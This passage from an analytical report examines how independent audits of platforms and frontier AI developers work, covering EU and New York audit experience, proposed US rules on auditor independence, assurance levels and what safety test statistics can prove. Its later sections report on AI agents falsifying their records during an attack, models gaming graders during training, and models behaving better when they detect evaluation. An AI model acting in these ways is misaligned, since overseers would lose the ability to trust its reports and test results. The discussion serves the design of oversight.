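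FTI's conclusion about the API is harder to excuse. FTI tried to use the API and got an error message denying it access. It recorded this near the back of its report but still concluded that X complied. The Commission said the failed test "alone points to a lack of compliance". FTI had found X's instructions unclear and may have suspected that the mistake was its own. In that case it should have withheld a conclusion, as it did on other duties. FTI seems to have been wrong on its own evidence, and no difference in period or criteria explains the error.

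This is one audit of one platform, and FTI was the most critical of the auditors. KPMG counted 15 Commission investigations by January 2026. Only three had finished, two with commitments from the platform and one with X's fine. So for most of the duties that EY, Deloitte and KPMG approved, no authority with the power to investigate has yet ruled on whether the auditors were right.

### X replaces its auditor

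FTI was the only first-year auditor to give negative opinions on how a platform managed its risks. It found, for instance, that X had not properly assessed the effects of its recommender systems. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but couldn't produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired BDO.

BDO followed the industry group's advice, and its September 2025 report on X contains no conclusions on the duties under investigation. KPMG found that the report gave no individual duty a negative grade. By that measure it was X's best year, but the Commission fined X three months later. BDO still gave a negative overall opinion, which KPMG attributes to the number of open investigations.

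X may have had other reasons to change auditors. The Act doesn't require a platform to keep the same one, and some European audit rules make companies rotate theirs. But of the 19 platforms that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had switched. Whatever X's motive, other auditors will have noticed that the firm with the harshest findings on risk lost its client.

Wikipedia's audits suggest the opposite. Wikipedia received no negative grades in the first year and the highest share of any service in the second, apparently from the same auditor, Holistic AI. KPMG's method exaggerates the change, because the auditor graded whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each grade to every duty within the article. Still, Holistic AI was willing to grade an existing client much more harshly.

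### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, a New York City law has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The main measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

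The auditor decides almost everything beyond the required calculation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. They also don't specify whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. A tool might rank men and women equally while recruiters consistently pass over the women it recommends, and only a test of the whole process would reveal that. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an audit that adds checks on governance and risk to the required calculation, so two "bias audits" of the same tool could examine very different things.

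Data are also a problem. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) analyses audits done under the law and lists data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups among the main difficulties. Both researchers work for Eticas, an audit firm that has built compliance software for employers. A precise ratio is of little use if the employer doesn't know the sex or race of many of its applicants.

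But most employers had no audit done at all. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months, and employers had "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covered them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13.

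These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so a company whose recruiters have the final say can decide that its software isn't covered. Outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the law. Employers also had a reason to interpret the law narrowly, because publishing a poor ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit, while *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) puts the penalty for a first violation at $500.

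The city's consumer protection department was responsible for enforcing the rules. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of its enforcement. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

The auditors who have written about their work under this law are mostly small specialists, so experience with the law is poor evidence about large firms, though it is better evidence about mandates. If frontier developers could decide for themselves which of their models needed an audit, that decision would matter much more than the quality of the auditors.

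### What an audit adds when someone can check it

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, three months before FTI started work, and ran its own tests of the archive. It still cited FTI's work as evidence against X, including a failed API test and a complaint that the search results were too hard for an average user. FTI's record of what it tried was useful even though its conclusion was wrong. BDO said nothing about the same duties, so the Commission had nothing comparable from BDO to cite.

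A regulator can only use such a record if it is detailed enough, and many first-year reports were not. For one Facebook test, EY wrote that it "inspected a submission" and confirmed that the sender got a receipt. It didn't explain how it chose the submission or whether it checked any others. Vague descriptions are hard to prove wrong, so the platforms' lawyers might prefer them, and so might an auditor worried about liability.

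The Commission could also check FTI's work because anyone could try to search X's archive. Nobody outside a frontier developer can do the same with an unreleased model or its training records. To check Accenture's report on such a model, a regulator would need its own access and staff who could repeat the tests. If it had neither, it could confirm that the report existed but not whether it was right, much like New York's consumer department.

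## Which rules could protect an evaluator's findings from its client?

Most governments lack the staff to catch an evaluator's mistakes by repeating its tests. They could instead adopt rules that give the evaluator less reason to please its client. California and Illinois enacted some in 2026, and members of Congress proposed stronger ones. Nearly all of these laws and proposals let the developer choose its auditor, so the auditor's independence depends largely on their conflict-of-interest rules.

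### Other business, disclosure and funding

A ban on selling other services makes a firm choose between evaluating a developer and profiting from its products. This removes the self-interest that worries Accenture's critics and most of the self-review threat. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal led by Miles Brundage, calls for strict boundaries between assurance and consulting, and for audit firms to avoid depending on one client. Other fields typically limit one client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, though the paper suggests AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. Accenture would easily meet the revenue limit while breaking the ban, so the limit can't replace the ban.

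The drawback of a ban is that some capable firms will stop doing evaluations. Accenture, for example, would probably choose its Claude practice over evaluation, because the practice is likely worth more.

Disclosure costs firms much less, since nobody has to give up business. It warns readers about a conflict but leaves the conflict in place, so it seems best suited to small or indirect ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer under audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Many specialists hold shares from earlier jobs, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. Excluding all these specialists could leave too few qualified auditors.

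With pooled funding, a body collects money from several sources and pays the evaluators, so no developer can cut off a critic's fee. The paper lists levies on the industry, funds run by regulators, and payments from insurers or from businesses that use AI in high-risk work. It focuses mostly on insurers and regulators. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it should want an accurate report. Two of the paper's many co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which may benefit from this idea. An insurer also pays only up to its policy limit, so it has little reason to find out whether a disaster would cost ten or a thousand times that limit.

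A levy would have to be fairly large. The federal FRONTIER Act bill defines a "very large" developer partly as one that has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. A levy of 0.1% on that sum would raise about $3.3 million a year, enough for seven evaluators at the cost per person in AVERI's budget. A 1% levy would pay for about 70. The fund would also have to cover computing, or evaluators would still depend on free credits from developers, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

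*Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't recommend a particular source of funding because there is so little evidence about which works best, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. In September, Anthropic was still planning to pay Accenture directly.

### Choosing evaluators and limiting their terms

If an outside body assigns the evaluator, the developer can't reward a lenient report with another contract or threaten to hire someone else. Random assignment was part of the reform that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. It would work less well for frontier models, because an evaluator who understands biological weapons may know little about deceptive AI. The assigning body would have to match skills to tasks and would sometimes have only one or two candidates. The developer should probably be able to object to a candidate on stated grounds, such as poor security.

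A fixed term protects an evaluator from dismissal after a harsh report. Rotation replaces the evaluator after some years, before its relationship with the developer becomes too friendly, and the next evaluator may find what the last one missed. But each new evaluator needs time to learn the developer's systems. If the developer picks the replacement, rotation also gives the developer regular chances to find someone more lenient, so rotation works better when someone else assigns the evaluators.

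Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a developer and an evaluator. They discourage evaluators from going easy on a future employer and keep someone who has just left Anthropic from judging their own work or their friends' work. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports waiting periods in both directions but recognises that long ones could exclude much of a small field. As a compromise, it would let recent employees do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor with no such ties. Because the lead auditor could be just a front for those employees, the paper suggests making lead auditors sign their findings.

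California's legislators weakened this safeguard. An earlier version of AB 1405, their law on AI auditors, barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

### Licences, inspections, liability and second opinions

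A licence sets a minimum standard of competence, and the evaluator can lose it through a decision no client controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a basic credential with extra endorsements for specialties such as alignment or biosecurity. People without the credential could still do limited technical work. Licensing could keep out capable newcomers, or test their paperwork instead of their skill. Official standards can also take years to change, which is too slow for AI systems that change within months.

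A body that inspects auditors makes it more likely that someone will discover a bad report. The paper's model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron and other scandals to oversee the auditors of listed companies. An AI version could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and check whether the conclusions match. To stop AI companies or audit firms from controlling this body, the paper recommends that many of its board members come from outside both industries. It would take years to set up, though, and developers would have to trust another organisation with their secrets.

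Liability makes a careless evaluator pay for the harm it failed to prevent. But a non-profit like METR couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster. Accenture could pay far more, so liability is a better deterrent against carelessness there. Evaluators facing such large claims might also refuse to examine the most dangerous models. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protecting evaluators from liability if they follow established best practice.

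A second evaluator can expose bias and honest mistakes. A second evaluator is much less useful if the same developer chooses and pays both, because they share a motive to please it. Two teams also take up more of the developer's time, and each may assume the other has checked something.

### What the American texts require

In December 2026 none of the new American audit rules yet governs anyone who examines a frontier model.

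California's SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that no developer has to hire an IVO. A developer might do so anyway, because courts can treat an audit that follows the state's standards as relevant evidence if a model causes harm. An early version of the bill made certification a defence against lawsuits over such harm. Dropping that provision was wise, since it would have made a lenient certifier very valuable.

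AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029, but it covers only audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. It probably doesn't cover most of Faculty's announced work at Anthropic, such as red-teaming and alignment assessment.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

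The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is still a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced and referred to House committees on 23 July, and Congress had taken no further action by early September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would create a yearly compliance audit for large developers and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO for the very largest. It would also override state audit requirements such as Illinois's, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

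| Text | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Conflicts barred | Access owed | What is published | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Developer, if it wants one | Developer may, at market rates | Fees tied to results; operational dependence on the developer | None specified | No duty to publish audits; IVOs report yearly to the state on methods and funding | State agency, which can end a designation |
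| AB 1405 | Developer | Developer may | Ties likely to impair objectivity; reviewing one's own work | None specified, but the auditor must report gaps | Auditors' registration details, not their audits | State agency, or the accountancy board for accountants |
| SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Financial interests beyond the fee; fees tied to results | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | Developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years | The attorney general enforces the act |
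| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer | A financial interest in either direction; fees tied to results | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | No licensing body |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Apparently the developer | Lack of independence from the AI industry | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted, on request | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | A Commerce Department official |

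The Illinois entries are based on law firms' summaries: Wilson Sonsini on access, DLA Piper (2026) on record-keeping, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* on enforcement.

The compliance audits in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act are limited because they mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, much as European auditors graded platforms by the platforms' own definitions. An IVO under the federal bill would also judge whether the framework is good enough.

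The IVO rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give evaluators more protection than any of the other texts would. An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer would have little chance to bargain over a finding before the government saw it. Officials could challenge the developer's redactions or order a new assessment to check the first. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

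However, the bill would largely shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and an IVO that had met its obligations could not be held liable. This would encourage cautious organisations to enter the field, but losing the licence would be the main penalty for careless work.

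The bill's safety standard could also favour a firm that sells AI. An IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Accenture tells clients how much they could gain from Claude, so it might sincerely overestimate those benefits.

AB 1405 bars an audit firm from punishing an employee who reports the firm's suspected violations to the authorities. A junior auditor who saw managers soften a finding to protect another part of the business could report them. This protection would suit any evaluator inside a large company. But the audit report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

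### The EU code and the White House Accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model's release, at least when they can find qualified assessors. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers that don't want an evaluation a reason not to search hard for an assessor.

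The White House Accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Signatories promise to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators, with an independent board committee overseeing the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise while commissioning very different assessments. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism seems fair.

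It isn't clear which evaluators the signatories have appointed under the Accord. Anthropic is working with Accenture, METR and SecureBio, and OpenAI has named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. But both companies had promised to host outside evaluators before they signed, and neither appears to have said which of these organisations, if any, it is using to fulfil the Accord. NDTV Profit listed Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the other signatories, and there seems to be no public list of their appointments.

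### Where would Accenture qualify?

| Text | Could Accenture examine Anthropic? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Possibly | Whether internal barriers would be enough, and whether using Claude Code counts as operational dependence |
| AB 1405 | Probably not, for the audits it covers | Which business ties would "reasonably be expected" to impair objectivity |
| SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit | Unclear | What counts as a "financial interest" |
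| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Probably not | How regulators would define independence from the AI industry |
| EU code | Unclear | How much other business an "independent" evaluator may do with the developer |
| White House Accord | Apparently yes | Nearly everything |

The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "financial interest". If the phrase covers only investments such as shares, Accenture may well pass. The Illinois wording looks less favourable to Accenture. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the act, says the act bars any financial interest between auditor and developer except payment for the service. The exception suggests that other payments count as financial interests. Accenture buys Claude Code from Anthropic, and the two companies agreed to co-fund a centre. Income from Accenture's own clients is harder to classify,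 because it doesn't come from Anthropic.

AB 1405's rule against reviewing one's own work is also uncertain. Its main example is a system that the auditor designed or installed "for the auditee". Accenture installs Claude for banks and hospitals, so it could argue that an audit of Anthropic doesn't involve its own work. The broader rule on business ties would probably still bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic, but Accenture could register as an auditor, since registration isn't approval to audit any particular company.

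Under California's AB 1405, a licensed accounting firm automatically meets the independence rules if it follows its profession's standards, and the state accountancy board would investigate it. Accenture isn't an accounting firm, so it would have to meet the new rules directly.

The federal IVO licence is the hardest for Accenture to get, because it has major agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Accenture couldn't easily avoid the problem by working as METR's subcontractor, since subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. But if officials read "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" very strictly, almost nobody would qualify, because even an IVO with no other ties would apparently earn its fees from AI developers.

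### Capacity and auditor shopping

The strongest argument for competing licensed verifiers is that they would build capacity that hardly exists today. If the law required every large developer to hire one, new firms could borrow money and train staff with some confidence of finding customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that a large and varied pool encourages better methods and makes the field less vulnerable to one organisation's blind spots. A private verifier can also pay more than a government, which helps it compete with developers for staff. Fathom, the non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, was the source of California's bill, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

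One objection is that developers would look for the most lenient verifier. Strict firms would lose business and might relax their standards to win it back. Shopping for a verifier can mislead the public even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five verifiers judge independently, and each has a 30% chance of approving a model whose safety is doubtful. If a regulator assigns one of them, the chance of approval is 30%. If the developer can privately sound out all five and hire whichever seems most favourable, it needs only one that would approve, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

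If the regulator assigned two verifiers and required both to approve, the chance of wrongly approving a model would fall to 9%, though more models that deserved approval would also be blocked. These numbers are invented, and real verifiers would agree more often because they share methods and training, so shopping for a verifier and getting a second opinion would both have less effect. But letting the developer choose can still undo much of the benefit of having more verifiers.

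The FRONTIER Act would partly deter leniency by threatening the verifier's licence, but somebody would first have to discover that the verified model was unsafe. The bill's rules for IVOs don't limit how often a developer can replace its verifier or require the developer to disclose which other verifiers it approached, though regulators might be able to add such rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contract terms so that developers can't shop for a verifier that will accept less access or weaker publication rights.

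Licensing could also fail if demand grew too quickly. The bill's duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. If only one or two organisations qualified by then, officials would face pressure to license weaker ones, and developers would have little choice of IVO. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry. These reports might reveal a shortage early enough to delay the duty for some developers, which would be better than licensing firms that can't do the work.

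## How much assurance can an evaluation report give?

Rules that protect an evaluator from its client don't strengthen its evidence. A well-protected evaluator may still be able to report only that it tested one version of a model for three weeks and found nothing alarming. Accountants have standard wording to indicate how far readers can trust a conclusion like this, and AI evaluators could adopt it.

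### Two grades of assurance, and a report that gives none

Reasonable assurance is the higher of the two grades of assurance that accountants give. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past accounts. Under it, a practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level", then states an opinion. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from the British accountancy body ICAEW, says that this risk never reaches zero.

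For limited assurance, the practitioner gathers less evidence and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The practitioner reports only that they noticed nothing to suggest that the claim is false. The work must still meaningfully raise readers' confidence.

Agreed-upon procedures give no assurance. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of steps, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the facts, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. The External Reporting Board's *ISRS (NZ) 4400* (2021), New Zealand's edition of the international standard, requires the report to state that the practitioner doesn't vouch for the choice of steps and that further steps might have turned up other problems.

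Suppose a developer claims to have run all 24 tests in its safety policy before releasing a model. The wording below is invented but follows the form of each kind of report.

| Kind of report | Sample conclusion |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the developer's statement that it ran all 24 required tests before release is correct in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | "Based on the work we did and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong." |
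| Agreed-upon procedures | "We compared the policy's list of tests with the developer's log. The log held a result for each of the 24 tests, and every result was dated before release. We express no opinion." |

The third report is the most precise about what somebody checked, but the reader has to decide what to infer from a complete log. If an employee filled in the log without running the tests, it would still be true that the log was complete. To give reasonable assurance, the practitioner would probably have to read the raw results, repeat some of the tests and question the people who ran them. The reader can't tell from any of the three conclusions whether the 24 tests were any good.

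The choice of report also affects who can write it. Anyone who claims to follow ISAE 3000, accountant or not, is expected to follow the accountants' code of ethics or rules at least as demanding. Accenture sells joint products with Anthropic, so it would struggle to claim that a report on Anthropic followed the standard. Agreed-upon procedures don't always require independence, and when they don't, the report only has to disclose this.

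Consulting doesn't count as assurance under ISAE 3000, even when a consultant gives an honest opinion. Anthropic and Accenture don't appear to have said whether Faculty's reports will provide any level of assurance. Until they do, "evaluation" may mean no more than a list of findings.

### What a management-system certificate covers

A developer may also cite certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certification body checks whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, keeps records, reviews its own performance and corrects problems. Certificates typically last three years, with a smaller audit each year. Each covers only the scope written on it, which may be one product or one part of the company.

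To award the certificate, an auditor has to establish that the developer has a process for assessing risk. The auditor doesn't have to try to extract weapon instructions from the model, look for hidden aims or decide how much risk is too much, so the certificate doesn't cover the safety of any model. A developer that made a bad decision could still meet the standard if it documented the decision well.

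Some newer schemes add technical tests. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over data, with tests of AI agents that the assessor repeats every quarter. This is better than checking paperwork alone, but Desai warns that customers could mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

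### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* adapts assurance grades to frontier developers. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor sees and how much they take on trust.

| Level | Time | Evidence and access | A conclusion it could support | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; its chain of thought; a few internal documents and interviews | "In three weeks of testing we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks" | $300,000–$600,000 |
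| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Adds output probabilities, samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents and interviews across departments; the auditor repeats some internal tests | "We reproduced the company's capability tests, and it followed its release process for this model" | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | Adds the internals of every model, automated monitoring, and authority to examine anything | "The company has made no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" | Several million dollars a year |
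| AAL-4, very high | Continuously, on the assumption that the company may be lying | Adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | "The company kept to the agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose guesses, as Brundage and his co-authors acknowledge.

At the first two levels, an auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but must assume the company isn't lying. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says and may not notice that its practice differs from its documents. An AAL-2 auditor checks statements against direct evidence and confirms that the tested model is the one the company deploys, but could still miss a secret training run. An AAL-3 audit should reveal most concealment. AAL-4 is for agreements in which each side expects the other to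 cheat, such as one between the United States and China.

These levels don't correspond exactly to the accountants' grades, although AAL-1 is also called "limited assurance". An AAL reflects both how much of the company the auditor has examined and how sure the auditor is. An accountant could give reasonable assurance that a developer ran 24 tests while falling far short of AAL-3.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and recommends that the most advanced companies reach AAL-2 soon. It suggests that "most advanced" could mean any company that has built a system in the past year that was within three months of the best at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic would surely qualify. In January 2026 the paper projected that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. It projected that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if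 heavy investment began soon.

The independence rules also get stricter at each level. AAL-1 requires little more than disclosure of conflicts, AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods and a range of clients, and AAL-3 requires strict separation from consulting, which the paper describes as preferable at every level. Accenture could probably meet the AAL-1 rule by disclosing its Claude business in each report, but at AAL-3 it could not both sell Claude and evaluate it.

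### Where the 2026 engagements fall

Nobody appears to have graded the year's engagements on this scale, so the placements below are the author's judgement, based on the terms that companies and evaluators have published. A reasonable person might place some of them a level higher or lower.

METR's review of internal models at four developers is one of the harder cases to classify. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the companies as a whole, and METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not the companies release anything. That breadth is typical of AAL-2, but METR depended heavily on information the companies supplied, which is typical of AAL-1.

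| Engagement | Placement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's test of Astra | Below AAL-1 | Four business days and a reduced scope |
| METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face attack | AAL-1 | Rich logs and interviews, but six days on site and one incident |
| METR's review of four developers | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Broad, but reliant on what the companies supplied |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | AAL-1 | Six weeks on one part of OpenAI's testing |
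| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Partly AAL-2 | Four months with training records, but one type of risk and interviewees whom OpenAI selects |
| METR's assessment at OpenAI | Partly AAL-2 | Checkpoints and monitoring records, but from a single training run |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Probably AAL-2 | Employee-like access, though much depends on how long it lasts and what METR examines |
| Faculty's work at Anthropic | Unclear | No published terms |

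Goodfire isn't in the table because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the engagements comes close to AAL-3, since no evaluator appears to have the authority to examine whatever it chooses. Even AAL-1 is better than much ordinary practice. The head of policy at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

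### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Testing a model at any of these levels usually means drawing a conclusion from a sample. Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. ("Independent" here means that the result of one trial doesn't affect another, and has nothing to do with who pays the evaluator.) If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The evaluator can work out which failure rate would make such a run only 5% likely:

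(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

If an evaluator sees no failures in a set of trials, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the evaluator would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a model used 10 million times a day would fail about 10,000 times daily. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't rule out 10,000. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the evaluator would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

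The 10,000 figure assumes that the trials resemble everything people do with the model. If the trials tested only requests for help with weapons, and one use in 100,000 is such a request, the model would receive 100 of them a day and, at a failure rate of 0.1%, give dangerous help about once every ten days. These failures would be much rarer, but each could be far more serious, so a report should state which kinds of requests its failure rate covers.

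The trials also have to be independent, and in AI tests they often aren't. An evaluator might write 30 scenarios and run 100 slightly different versions of each. If the versions of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the 3,000 trials provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. In the worst case, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 9.5%, or 950,000 failures a day. A report that gives only the total number of trials could therefore overstate the evidence by a factor of a hundred.

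### Why real confidence is lower

Even with perfectly independent trials, the calculation applies only to the model, setting and kinds of request that the evaluator tested, and real users go beyond all three.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from test results about what happens outside the specific settings of the test. Suppose 1% of real uses are of a kind the evaluator never thought to include, and the model fails in 5% of them. Those uses alone would produce 5,000 failures a day, even if the model had passed all 3,000 trials. Attackers make this worse because they search for weak points and reuse whatever works.

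The difficulty grows as developers connect models to tools and to each other. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from model to system to groups of agents adds sources of variation to the results. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents made plans on a shared message board, which an evaluator testing one agent by itself would not have seen. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to models, was still an open question when the international network of public institutes met in July.

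Models also change after evaluators test them. A developer may train the model further, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust a filter or give it a new tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The clearest evidence from 2026 concerns changes during training. Apollo Research reports from joint work with OpenAI that models can increasingly favour what scores well with the person or program grading them over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning goes on. An evaluator who tests an early checkpoint could easily miss this. Public evidence about changes after release seems thinner, perhaps because outsiders rarely learn what a developer has altered.

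Reports could deal with some of this by expiring. The paper suggests that each conclusion should name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it applies to, and lapse after any material change. But nobody has agreed on what counts as material. Developers update their models so often that most reports would lapse within weeks under a strict rule, while under a loose one they could stay in force after the models they describe had been replaced. Assessing developers continuously and publishing a detailed report at least every quarter, as GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests, would be more practical.

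Evaluation awareness is the hardest problem, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research says its work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models think nobody is watching. OpenAI relies on such tests, so he has little reason to exaggerate their weakness.

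If the model recognises 90% of the trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises to about 1%, or 100,000 failures a day, and the evaluator wouldn't know which 300 trials they were. If the model recognised every trial, the evaluator could put no useful limit on how often it misbehaves elsewhere.

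Testing still has some value. In Transluce's experiment, telling a model that it was talking to an AI lab's employee had only small effects on average. Mallen thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. Some failures also don't depend on the model's motives. For example, if a model gives dangerous help even when it detects that it is being tested, the evaluator has found a real problem.

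Evaluators can also study what a model did when it had no particular reason to suspect a test. Apollo plans to look for attempts at subversion in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and to assess whether the reasoning behind any attempt could be detected. This is probably the best available check on evaluation awareness, but it requires far more access than running a test. It also depends on accurate records, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had learned to falsify their records.

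### Which claims can an evaluator support?

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or falsify. This is sensible because different claims need very different evidence. The table below ranks some common claims from easiest to hardest to support. It assumes suitable access and covers only whether the evaluator has the skill and methods, so a firm with a "yes" may still have a disqualifying conflict of interest.

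| Claim | Consultancy | Specialist | Strongest realistic conclusion today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer followed this procedure | Yes | Yes, with some help from auditors | Reasonable assurance |
| These security controls worked during this period | Yes | Some can | Reasonable assurance |
| The developer's test scores are reproducible | Only with a technical unit such as Faculty | Yes | Reasonable assurance, for the version tested |
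| These safeguards resisted these attacks | Yes, if its red team is good | Yes | A factual finding |
| The safeguards will resist other determined attackers | Not alone | Partly | Limited assurance, for a short time |
| The model lacks this dangerous capability | Not alone | Partly | Limited assurance |
| The model hasn't tried to subvert its developer during internal use | No | Perhaps | Limited assurance, if the logs are complete |
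| The model is aligned | No | No | None |

Confidence drops most in the middle of the table, between "These safeguards resisted these attacks" and "The safeguards will resist other determined attackers." The first claim describes a result that another evaluator can repeat. The second is a prediction about people who may be more skilled, have more time or know an unpublished trick. A change of verb tense can turn the first claim into the second, which a developer's marketing department would probably prefer.

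Consultancies do their best work on the claims near the top of the table, which are less exciting than claims about alignment but still worth checking. According to AISI's summary, France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out which decision their results will inform. For example, a regulator deciding whether to punish a broken promise needs the first claim in the table checked, but not the last.

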